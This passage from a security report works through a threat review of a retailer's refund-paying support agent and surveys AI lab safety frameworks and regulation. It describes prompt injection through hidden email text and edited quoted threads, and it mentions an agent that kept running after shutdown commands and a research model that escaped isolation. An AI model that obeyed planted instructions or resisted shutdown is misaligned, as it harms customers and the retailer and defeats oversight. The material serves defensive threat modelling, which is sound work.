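| Model | Hidden text in an email gets it to request a refund | Elevation of privilege |
| Refund service | False claims use up the day's 50 refunds, and genuine customers wait | Denial of service |
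| Log | It records each refund but not the text that led to it | Repudiation |

Without the logged text, nobody could later tell whether a strange refund came from a hostile email or from the model's own mistake.

### Going through the OWASP entries

The team then marks each of the ten entries in the 2026 LLM list "applies", "does not apply" or "unknown". Every verdict needs a reason, so that someone can check in six months whether the reason still holds.

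| Entry | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Applies | Emails, delivery notes and help pages all reach the model as text |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Applies | Order records contain home addresses, and replies leave the company |
| Excessive agency | Applies | The agent pays refunds without approval |
| Supply chain | Unknown | Nobody has a list of the outside libraries in the program |
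| Data and model poisoning | Applies | The retailer trains no model, but an outside agency can edit the help pages |
| Unbounded consumption | Unknown | Nobody has measured what the longest email thread costs to process |
| Misinformation | Applies | A wrong answer about returns can lead to a refund |
| Hidden context exposure | Applies | The agent's instructions describe when it may refund without a return |
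| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Does not apply | The help search matches keywords and uses no embeddings (numerical representations of text) |
| Improper output handling | Unknown | The staff console may load images named in the model's text |

An entry marked "unknown" tends to become "does not apply" by launch day unless it has a name and a date beside it. A developer settles the last unknown in ten minutes by getting the agent to write a reply that contains an image address. The console fetches the image, so the entry applies. The cost question takes longer to settle. HackerDNA, a security training company, points out in its 2026 guide to the list that limiting the number of requests is not enough, because some requests cost far more than others.

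Excessive agency needs more than one line, because the agent has too much functionality, too many permissions and too much freedom. It does not need the forgotten gift-card option, its order lookup runs under a database account that can also edit orders, and nobody approves the refunds.

Because the agent can spend money, the Agentic Top 10 applies too. Goal hijack, tool misuse and identity abuse mostly repeat what the team has already found, and the team groups the agentic supply chain entry with the item it marked "unknown" earlier. The team rules out insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures and unexpected code execution because the retailer has a single agent with no tool for running programs. Human-agent trust exploitation applies because staff will approve the larger refunds after reading the agent's summary. The team marks rogue agents "unknown" because it cannot tell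 from a diagram what goals the model will pursue.

The memory poisoning entry applies even though the agent keeps no memory between conversations, because the email thread works as a memory that the customer controls. When customers reply to old emails, their mail programs quote the whole thread. A sender can edit the quoted part and insert a line in which the agent "already agreed" to a refund.

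OWASP's scoring scheme, AIVSS, uses a list of ten agentic risks that differs slightly from the Agentic Top 10. One of them is that nobody can trace an agent's actions, which matches the gap in the retailer's log. OWASP says the Agentic Top 10 is derived from the AIVSS list, so the two are not independent.

### Two threats that STRIDE did not turn up

Last Christmas the retailer gave customers ninety days to return gifts, and the help page announcing the extension is still online. In April a customer asks about a coat bought sixty days ago. The agent finds the old page and refunds the coat, although the normal limit is thirty days. As with the invented returns policy, no attacker is involved, so a reviewer working only from STRIDE would probably miss this failure.

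OWASP's Misinformation entry does cover it. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that OWASP recommends grounding answers in authoritative and current sources, among other measures. The word "current" gives a reviewer a reason to look for old help pages. Because this example is invented, it can show how a catalogue helps but not how often.

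An employee from the returns desk identifies the other threat. The retailer often runs three-for-two offers. A customer takes three jumpers priced at $60 each and pays $120, but the order database lists every jumper at $60 and puts the discount on a separate line. Staff know to allow for the discount, but the agent ignores it, so a customer who returns the jumpers one at a time receives three $60 refunds, or $180 for a $120 purchase. Each refund is under the limit and is for an item the customer actually returned.

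Someone could classify this as Misinformation or tool misuse after it happened, but neither entry would have led a reviewer to a discount line in the order database. An outside security consultant would have been unlikely to find it either, which is a good reason to invite the returns staff to the meeting.

### Would an adapted version of STRIDE have done better?

Several researchers have tried to adapt STRIDE to AI. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep the six categories but give each a new meaning. Tampering becomes data or model poisoning, information disclosure becomes model inversion (recovering training data by querying the model), and elevation of privilege becomes bypassing the model's safety training. The new meanings are useful to a company that trains models. The retailer rents its model and would be worse off without the old meanings, because its most worrying leak is through an ordinary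 database lookup, which doesn't involve training data.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. That seems the better choice for the retailer, since it gives the hostile email its own category without removing any of the others. But because the new category is still about attacks, it gives reviewers no particular reason to look for an old returns page.

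Bandara and colleagues also automate the work. Three image-reading models examine the system diagram, and a language model merges their findings into one threat model. The researchers trained the image-reading models on part of a set of about 1,200 computer-generated records, each pairing a diagram with its threats. Such a tool might well spot a missing check between the model and the refund service. It could not find the three-for-two problem, because the discount line does not appear on the diagram.

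Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose a procedure close to the retailer's. The team draws the data flows, applies ATLAS, the OWASP list or STRIDE, records each threat using ATLAS, and adds ATLAS's mitigations. They also report that researchers have no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. Without one, it is hard to show that any of these adaptations works better than plain STRIDE used alongside a catalogue.

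### Four scenarios and two scorers

The team writes each threat as a scenario with a cause, a path and a loss, because nobody can tell from a finding like "Prompt injection: high" what to fix or when the fix has worked.

| Scenario | Cause | Path | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted refund | The refund service trusts any request up to $200 | A sender hides an instruction in an email, and the agent requests a refund that nobody is owed | Up to $200 per refund |
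| Order leak | The program cannot tell who sent an email | A stranger asks about another person's order, and the agent replies with the details | A customer's address and purchases |
| Old returns page | An expired page is still online | The agent applies last Christmas's ninety-day limit | The price of each late return |
| Three-for-two refund | Order records list items at full price | A customer returns discounted items one at a time | $60 in the jumper example |

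A security engineer and the customer service manager now separately score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. The engineer uses the scales of Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, on which a likelihood of 1 means an attack that takes significant resources and has no public tools, and 5 means one that a person with minimal expertise can carry out with automated tools. Impact on these scales runs from a negligible loss of quality to a catastrophe such as leaking personal data. The manager judges likelihood by how often each scenario will happen, and impact by money and angry customers.

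| Scenario | Engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Order leak | 4 × 5 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Planted refund | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Old returns page | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Three-for-two refund | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 × 3 = 15 |

The engineer's top scenario is the manager's last, and vice versa. If the team has time to fix only two scenarios before launch, both scorers would choose the planted refund but disagree about the other. Averaging the scores arguably makes things worse, because it ranks the planted refund first, with a score of 14, when neither scorer did.

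Both sets of scores are defensible. The engineer's scales fit poorly where there is no attacker. Returning a jumper takes no expertise or tools, so the three-for-two refund might deserve a likelihood of 5 instead of 2 by the wording of the scale. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The manager gave the order leak a 3 for impact, assuming that replies go to the email address on the order, but they go to whoever wrote in. Finding this error is the most useful result of the scoring, and averaging the scores would have hidden it. For the remaining disagreements, the team requires a fix before launch for anything that either scorer puts at 12 or above, which is where "high" begins on the engineer's scale. Only the old returns page falls below that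 threshold.

### What AIVSS adds

OWASP designed AIVSS for scoring weaknesses in agents. The current draft is version 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced in March. It begins with a score from CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds to it according to how much freedom the agent has:

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

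B is the CVSS base score. F is the sum of the scores for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M ranges from 1 for weak or no controls down to 0.67 for strong ones.

For the planted refund, B might be 5.3, the value OWASP's document gives for a flaw that any ordinary user can reach over the internet and that has a small effect on data integrity. The agent gets a full point each for autonomy, taking instructions in natural language and unpredictability. It gets half a point each for its tools, its use of context, its patchy logs and its short-term memory, and nothing for the remaining three factors. So F is 5. With T at 0.97 and no controls, the score is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 7.6. OWASP calls anything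 from 7.0 to 8.9 high.

A second scorer who marks three of those features half a point lower gets 6.9, which is medium. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, meaning that their order matters but the distances between them mean little. It advises teams to ignore differences within a band and act on those that cross bands. That is sensible in principle, but here three half-point differences in judgement are enough to change the band.

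One of OWASP's worked examples has the same problem. In it, an attacker slowly shifts an online assistant's goal, and the score rises from a CVSS base of 2.1 to 7.1, partly because the assistant gets a full point for self-modification. OWASP's rubric requires a full point to go to an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. Half a point, arguably generous, would make the score 6.7, or medium.

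AIVSS has advantages over scoring only likelihood and impact. Two scorers who disagree can see which factor they disagree about, such as autonomy, and check it. OWASP also concludes that when most of the score comes from the agent's freedom, as in the example that rises from 2.1, restricting the agent will help more than patching the flaw.

OWASP's scoring method is less good at ranking threats. Its ten worked examples have base scores between 2.1 and 9.4, but all ten end up rated high or critical. None of the ten features covers the amount of money at stake, so cutting the refund limit from $200 to $50 changes the score only if the scorer counts the lower limit as a control.

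*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) goes further by weighting severe outcomes more heavily, adjusting for five more factors, such as context and technical exposure, and running simulations to show how much a score could vary. Reporting the planted refund's score as a range would be more honest than reporting either 7.6 or 6.9, but the manager could not have learned from simulations where the replies go.

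### Putting a limit on the loss

For the planted refund, the team can calculate the worst case instead of arguing about likelihood. Fifty automatic refunds a day at $200 each is $10,000 a day. If the limits were 20 refunds a day at $50 each, the agent could pay out at most $1,000 a day, even if every email was hostile and every attack worked.

The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how easily somebody can fool the model, which is the number the team knows least about. It holds only if the refund service counts the refunds, because a hostile email can contradict an instruction telling the agent to stop after 20. The total loss also depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed. Over a three-day weekend, the original limits would allow a loss of $30,000 and the lower ones $3,000.

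Lower limits make more work for staff. Suppose the retailer expects 35 refund requests under $200 on an ordinary day, 18 of them for $50 or less. Staff would then have to approve the other 17, which would take nearly an hour and a half at five minutes each. The lower limit also makes one of the STRIDE findings worse, because an attacker now needs only 20 false claims to use up the day's automatic refunds. The manager thinks the lower limits are worth these drawbacks for the first few months, and that seems right for a system with no track record.

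The limit does not fix the order leak. The team cannot recover an address once the agent has sent it, and even one leaked address a day is unacceptable.

### Controls and tests

According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to design the system to restrict what the model can do and what its output can reach. In September OWASP took over a donated Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help teams enforce such restrictions while an agent runs.

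Stevens's first control is a policy check before every tool call, which refuses anything the policy does not expressly allow. Stevens notes that the check runs inside the agent's own program, so it restrains a misled model but not an attacker who has taken over the program. Stevens also assumes that any code running in that program can use every credential the agent holds. The retailer therefore puts its most important rules outside the agent, in the refund service and the order database.

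| Scenario | Control | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Planted refund | The refund service enforces $50 per refund and 20 a day, and pays only to the original card | Plant instructions in emails, quoted threads and delivery notes; request a 21st refund, a $51 refund and a gift card |
| Order leak | The program fetches an order only after the customer has followed a link and logged in | Ask for customer B's order from customer A's account in forty different wordings |
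| Old returns page | Each help page gets an expiry date, and an editor removes last Christmas's page | Ask to return an item bought sixty days ago |
| Three-for-two refund | The refund service works from what the customer paid, and never refunds more than that in total | Buy three jumpers for $120 and return them one at a time |

The team also makes four small fixes, each of which closes a gap the review found. It changes the lookup's database account to read-only, deletes the gift-card option, switches off automatic images in the staff console and starts logging the text behind each refund.

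Every test needs a defined passing result. For the jumpers, the three refunds must total no more than $120. For the order leak, the tester should check the database log as well as the agent's reply. The test fails if the program fetched customer B's record, even if the reply doesn't mention it, because a differently worded request might reveal it.

Rules in ordinary software either work or have a bug, so a single 21st refund is enough to stop the launch. Measures that depend on the model may fail only some of the time, so a clean test doesn't rule out failure. Suppose the model obeys none of the testers' 150 hostile emails. When no attack succeeds, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at 3 divided by the number of trials, so the true success rate of such attacks could still be 2%. That assumes the attempts are independent and real attackers are no cleverer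 than the testers. At 2%, a thousand hostile emails would produce about 20 bad refunds, the new daily limit.

HackerDNA recommends starting with what the model can reach and testing planted instructions early. It puts attempts to get the model to say something outrageous last, because they make "the best screenshots and the least valuable findings". This is good advice for an agent that can pay refunds.

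The retailer's plan so far deals mostly with design. OWASP's guide to agentic threats has a similar scope, with a reference architecture, a threat model, mitigations and example threat models. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published in November 2026, is broader. It is for people who build and defend agents, and it covers identity and access, supply chains, testing and runtime protection for single agents and groups of agents throughout their working life.

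The retailer's weakest area within that scope is runtime. Nobody has decided who watches the refunds at night or how to turn the tool off. The team adds an alert that goes off at the tenth refund in an hour, and a switch in the refund service that the night supervisor can use without a developer's help. The switch has to be outside the agent so that it works even if the agent doesn't respond to shutdown commands. OWASP's AIVSS document includes a scenario in which a trading agent keeps running after commands to shut down, and staff have to cut its network connection by hand.

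### The sign-off and what reopens it

The sign-off should fit on one page, because the person who signs has to understand it. Who signs varies between companies. In this review it is the head of customer service, whose budget covers wrong refunds.

| Item | What the retailer records |
|---|---|
| System | Support agent, April version, with the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools |
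| Catalogues | OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) and Agentic Top 10 (December 2025) |
| Decision | Launch on Monday, provided every test in the table above has passed |
| Open question | The list of outside libraries, due from the lead developer within two weeks |
| Residual risk | Wrong refunds of up to $1,000 a day; occasional wrong answers about returns |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
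| Expiry | Six months after launch |

An estimated loss of "up to $1,000 a day" is much more useful here than a rating of "medium" because the head of customer service can compare it with the hour and a half of staff time that the agent saves by handling small refunds, or with what human staff already lose to false claims. If the figure is too high, the remedy is obvious. The cost of wrong answers is harder to estimate, so it is best to say so on the form and count the complaints.

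The question about libraries is still open, and a strict reviewer would hold the launch until somebody has the list of them. The retailer decides that it can tolerate two weeks without the list because the refund service enforces its limits whatever happens inside the agent's program. But a malicious library could misuse the agent's access to orders, so the owner is accepting a privacy risk along with the $1,000, and the form should record both.

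Finally, the team lists the changes that reopen the review. OWASP's AIVSS document recommends a new assessment at regular intervals, after a significant change in known attacks, and after a material change to the system, such as a new model, tool, memory store or outside connection. It also advises looking at how changes combine.

The retailer can make this more specific. A new model version means repeating the tests that depend on the model, but the arithmetic in the refund service stays valid. Higher refund limits mean redoing the loss calculation. If the help search starts using embeddings, the only "does not apply" entry in the LLM table is no longer true. If the agent starts reading attachments, strangers have a new way to get input to it.

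Some changes involve no software. A new kind of special offer could recreate the three-for-two problem in a different form, and developers would have no reason to notice, so the marketing department also needs a copy of the list.

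## How companies and AI laboratories organise the review, and which rules require it

At the retailer, the head of customer service signs a one-page form, and wrong refunds come out of that person's budget. In a company with hundreds of AI products, the engineers who know a system, the specialists who know the attacks and the manager who wants to launch are usually different people. The quality of the review depends on how the company brings them together and whether anyone can block a launch.

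### Reviews inside product development

Microsoft reviews AI systems through its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the security practices its engineers follow when building any software. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was expanding the SDL to cover risks specific to AI. Security staff and engineers are meant to write the requirements, model threats and try out controls on real workloads together. Microsoft's reason is that nobody has decades of proven practice with AI, so the requirements have to change quickly as engineers learn what works.

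Microsoft wants its guidance to feel like "partnership (not policing)". This is sensible for finding threats, because developers who aren't afraid of the reviewers are more likely to mention leftover features, such as a seasonal gift-card option. It is less helpful when a launch has to stop. In the Security Development Lifecycle as Microsoft described it in 2010, a security adviser examined each product in a Final Security Review before release. If the adviser and the product team could not agree about an unmet requirement, the team had to fix the problem or appeal to senior executives.

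Microsoft does threat modelling during design, well before deployment, because it considers security far cheaper to add then. Reviewers can work from the STRIDE threat categories and, for agents, from the taxonomy of failures that Microsoft's AI Red Team published in 2025. Microsoft formed the red team, a separate group of specialists, in 2018.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that the older methods need changing because engineers developed them for software with known code paths and predictable outputs, and generative AI often has neither. Microsoft accepts that teams cannot anticipate every misuse, and asks them to design systems so that failures are less likely or less damaging. The retailer did this when it put the refund limits in ordinary code. That code also needs review, particularly if AI helped to write it. Microsoft uses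 the SDL to govern AI-assisted engineering as well.

Google and Amazon both publish advice for companies that build on AI. Google's Secure AI Framework, from 2023, has a map of 15 risks, including prompt injection and "rogue actions". For each risk, the map shows whether the company that made the model, the company that uses it, or both are responsible for the controls. A retailer that rents its model, for example, could save some time by leaving the question of unauthorised training data to the supplier.

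Amazon sorts generative AI work into five scopes, ranging from staff using a public chatbot to a company training its own model. The retailer falls in the middle because it writes its own application around a model someone else trained. Amazon's threat modelling advice uses the same four questions as the Threat Modeling Manifesto and refers teams to published lists such as OWASP's to help answer "What can go wrong?" Under both Google's and Amazon's advice, the customer's own staff carry out the review, and neither company will stop the launch.

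Meta has gone furthest towards replacing human reviewers. For years, specialist employees had to approve changes to its apps before launch. In May 2025 National Public Radio, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones.

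Automating the easy cases could give reviewers more time for the hard ones, but somebody still has to recognise a hard case from the questionnaire answers. The retailer's team would have answered in good faith that refunds could go only to the original card, and an automated review based only on those answers would have missed the gift-card option.

### The short lists of the AI laboratories

An AI laboratory trains a model that thousands of companies will connect to tools the laboratory has never seen, so it cannot draw a diagram like the retailer's. Its review therefore starts from a few disasters that the model might cause or help someone else cause.

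OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released on May 28, covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The retailer's agent, which can lose at most $1,000 a day, would take about 2,700 years to lose $1 billion. OpenAI currently names four such risks and, for three of them, describes tiers of increasing capability that help it decide what safeguards a model needs.

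| Risk | What might happen | How far OpenAI has got |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model helps somebody carry out large, sophisticated attacks | Three tiers, which OpenAI uses in decisions |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model helps somebody make or use one | Three tiers, with most of the testing on biological threats |
| Harmful manipulation | Somebody uses the model to interfere in an election or mislead the public | No tiers yet |
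| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model | Three tiers, still exploratory except for AI that improves itself |

Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of evaluations with cutoff scores chosen in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has crossed a new capability threshold. A high score is not conclusive, because the tests measure the danger only indirectly, so OpenAI then uses expert red teaming and more expensive tests by outsiders. It treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

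Assuming the worst about an "unknown" is cautious, but it becomes impractical when a review covers many risks. A laboratory can do this for one of its four risks, but a retailer that did it for every unknown in OWASP's two lists would probably never deploy a system.

OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model without further controls if its residual risk is above the acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the retailer's list of changes that reopen the review.

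Review before launch covers some risks less well than others. OpenAI thinks that controls such as monitoring after launch may address manipulation, one of its four risks, better than evaluations before launch, so the review does relatively little for that risk. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

### Who can stop a model

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads both, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

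Much as at the retailer, the experts advise and the executives decide. This makes it clear who is responsible, but the people who can reject a warning also run the business that gains from the launch. The board committee is therefore more important than one might expect from its place at the end of the process.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outsiders who can publish a disagreement have some influence even if they have no vote on the launch.

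The same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage.

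| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, monitoring, and classifiers that catch dangerous requests |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

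The review before staff use is the most unusual part, because many companies treat launch as the day customers get the product. A model that can read source code and act on internal systems can do a lot of damage before customers get it. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolation in July. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now tests a model's alignment before staff use it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves, and also tests how easily people can monitor it. Before release, OpenAI adds automated attacks and, for its most capable models, testing by outsiders.

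A retailer could borrow the idea at little cost. If its own staff used the support agent for two weeks before customers did, that trial would also count as a launch. It would still need a review, though a smaller one, because the staff console displays text the model wrote and the agent can already read customers' addresses.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even earlier, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make the argument as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

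### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can still deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold, but only after it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to be rated Critical. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for release. Whether a Critical model is safe to launch therefore depends on how well OpenAI has measured its safeguards, which is harder for outsiders to judge than compliance with a flat ban.

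A laboratory's list can also go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023 and less than three years old, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI can at least revise its framework when it likes, although it could also lower a standard that had become inconvenient.

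Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies of the same general type. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common features it found include conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. METR cautions that each policy is distinct.

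Company policies differ most in which risks they cover and what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that does AI research. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covered these risks, and added cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to pause training unilaterally whenever its safeguards were not ready. It now relies more on publishing its plans and risk assessments. The change makes the policy easier to keep while racing with competitors, but less likely to stop a model.

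An AI laboratory's safety documents are useful evidence about its model, but they don't cover a retailer's refund service that uses the model, because the laboratory has never seen that service. They don't show whether a hostile email can get the model to issue a refund. A laboratory could find that a model is no help to bioterrorists, properly approve it, and sell it to a retailer whose order lookup has no login.

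### How many organisations review AI before they deploy it

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of survey respondents said that their organisation assesses the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% whose organisations review the tools periodically and 24% whose organisations review them once. Roughly a third of respondents said that their organisation had no such process.

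The World Economic Forum asked respondents whether their organisation has "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. A respondent could truthfully answer yes if the purchasing department sends each supplier a form, even if nobody has drawn a diagram, used a catalogue or ever delayed a launch. The term "AI tools" also suggests software that a company buys at least as much as an assistant it builds. The share of organisations that carry out anything like the retailer's review is therefore probably well below 64%.

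The respondents are not typical either. According to the World Economic Forum, 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries completed the survey between August and October 2025, including 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives. An organisation with a chief information security officer is more likely than a small retailer to have security processes, and that officer has some reason to report that they exist.

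More organisations probably assess AI tools than in 2024, but the World Economic Forum's phrase "nearly doubled" is more precise than the data allow. The reported share rose 27 points, from 37% to 64%. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which covers the earlier year, had only 321 qualified respondents. If both samples were random, the margins of error would be about 5 percentage points for the earlier year and 3 for the later one, far too small to explain the rise. But neither sample was random, and different people answered each year.

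Surveys by companies that sell AI security products deserve more suspicion, because these companies can sell more by reporting that customers are poorly prepared for the threat. Before using such a survey, a reader should at least find out whom the vendor asked and exactly what it asked them.

### What the law requires

Few rules written specifically for AI would require the retailer to review its support agent. The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps select job applicants or decides who gets credit. Those systems do not include agents that answer questions about coats and pay small refunds. EU data protection law does require the retailer to protect customers' addresses with security suited to the risk, but this duty also applies to ordinary databases.

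Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring a threat review for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must choose controls, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against metrics set in advance before it goes on the market. The provider must continue this process throughout the system's life. Article 9 does not name a risk catalogue. It also covers harm that involves no attacker, so a list of attacks alone would not be enough for the provider of a recruitment tool, for example.

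Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Unlike Article 9, it contains a short list of attacks. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against the following:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which somebody tampers with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model go wrong
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

A planted instruction in an email arguably belongs under the third item, although the drafters' examples come from older research on fooling classifiers.

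The Act originally applied both articles to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amended text of the Act gives the dates that apply.

The Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with these duties. Meta declined to sign. The code lists four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess, the same four as in OpenAI's table above. Signatories must also look for others.

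OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both this code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Act legally requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

### What standards and governments advise

The European standards body ETSI publishes EN 304 223, a baseline cybersecurity standard for AI models and systems. Organisations that adopt it must analyse the threats to their AI systems and repeat the analysis when they add or change a setting. Adoption is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. The standard gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks that a threat model should address. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Model inversion and membership inference both reveal information about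 training data, so they matter to a hospital that trains a model on patients' records but hardly at all to a retailer that rents a model.

The most relevant document for the retailer is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the New Zealand page for the guidance, dates it to May 1. The guidance is advisory but unusually direct about catalogues. The agencies recommend that organisations planning to deploy an agent do threat modelling with up-to-date lists such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS.

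One of the agencies' invented examples closely resembles the retailer's case. An agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts, and the organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly checking its permissions. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions approved at start-up, and the attacker moves on to other agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer launched before anyone had listed the outside libraries in its program. The agencies advise checking where each third-party component came from before including it, so two weeks after launch is too late.

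The guidance is also stricter than the retailer in saying that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Refunds of $50 are arguably low-risk, but home addresses are plainly sensitive. Taken literally, the advice would rule out many of the agents that companies most want. It is more useful as a reason to start small, and the agencies also recommend widening an agent's access in phases.

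The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that OWASP's 2025 LLM list and ATLAS focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. This warning was already somewhat out of date, since MITRE had added agent techniques to ATLAS by then and the guidance's own list of resources includes OWASP's Agentic Top 10. But the agencies also point out that many failures come from the way components interact, a problem that newer editions don't solve. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. That method starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid rather than a list of attacks, so it would give the retailer's team a reason to look for the old returns page.

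The agencies ask each organisation to define in its policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, but they do not say who should be able to stop a launch.

| Rule or guidance | Does it bind? | Does it name a list? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for the same providers | Yes, a short list of attacks to address "where appropriate" |
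| EU code of practice | Only its signatories, though the duties behind it are law | Yes, four risks, plus any others the company finds |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, for large developers of frontier models | It defines catastrophic risk but names no outside catalogue |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Only examples |
| The six agencies' guidance | No | It suggests OWASP and ATLAS |

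None of them, then, obliges anybody to work through the OWASP Top 10 or ATLAS.

### Should the law require a list?

Supporters of mandatory lists can point to the World Economic Forum's survey, in which a third of respondents said their organisations had no review process. Even a list of ten risks and a deadline would be an improvement for those organisations. A legal requirement also helps an employee who wants two more weeks before launch, because they can cite the law if the sales department objects.

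OpenAI's frameworks offer some evidence that risk lists change which risks companies consider. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its *Preparedness Framework*. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation among its four risks, most likely because the EU code includes it.

The same example also supports criticism of such lists, which led to an entry on manipulation much sooner than to a test for it. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, has set no tiers for it and expects to deal with it largely after launch. Few people know how to measure manipulation before a launch, and a company that says so publicly gives regulators something to ask about the following year, so a sceptic who called the entry a formality would be a little unfair.

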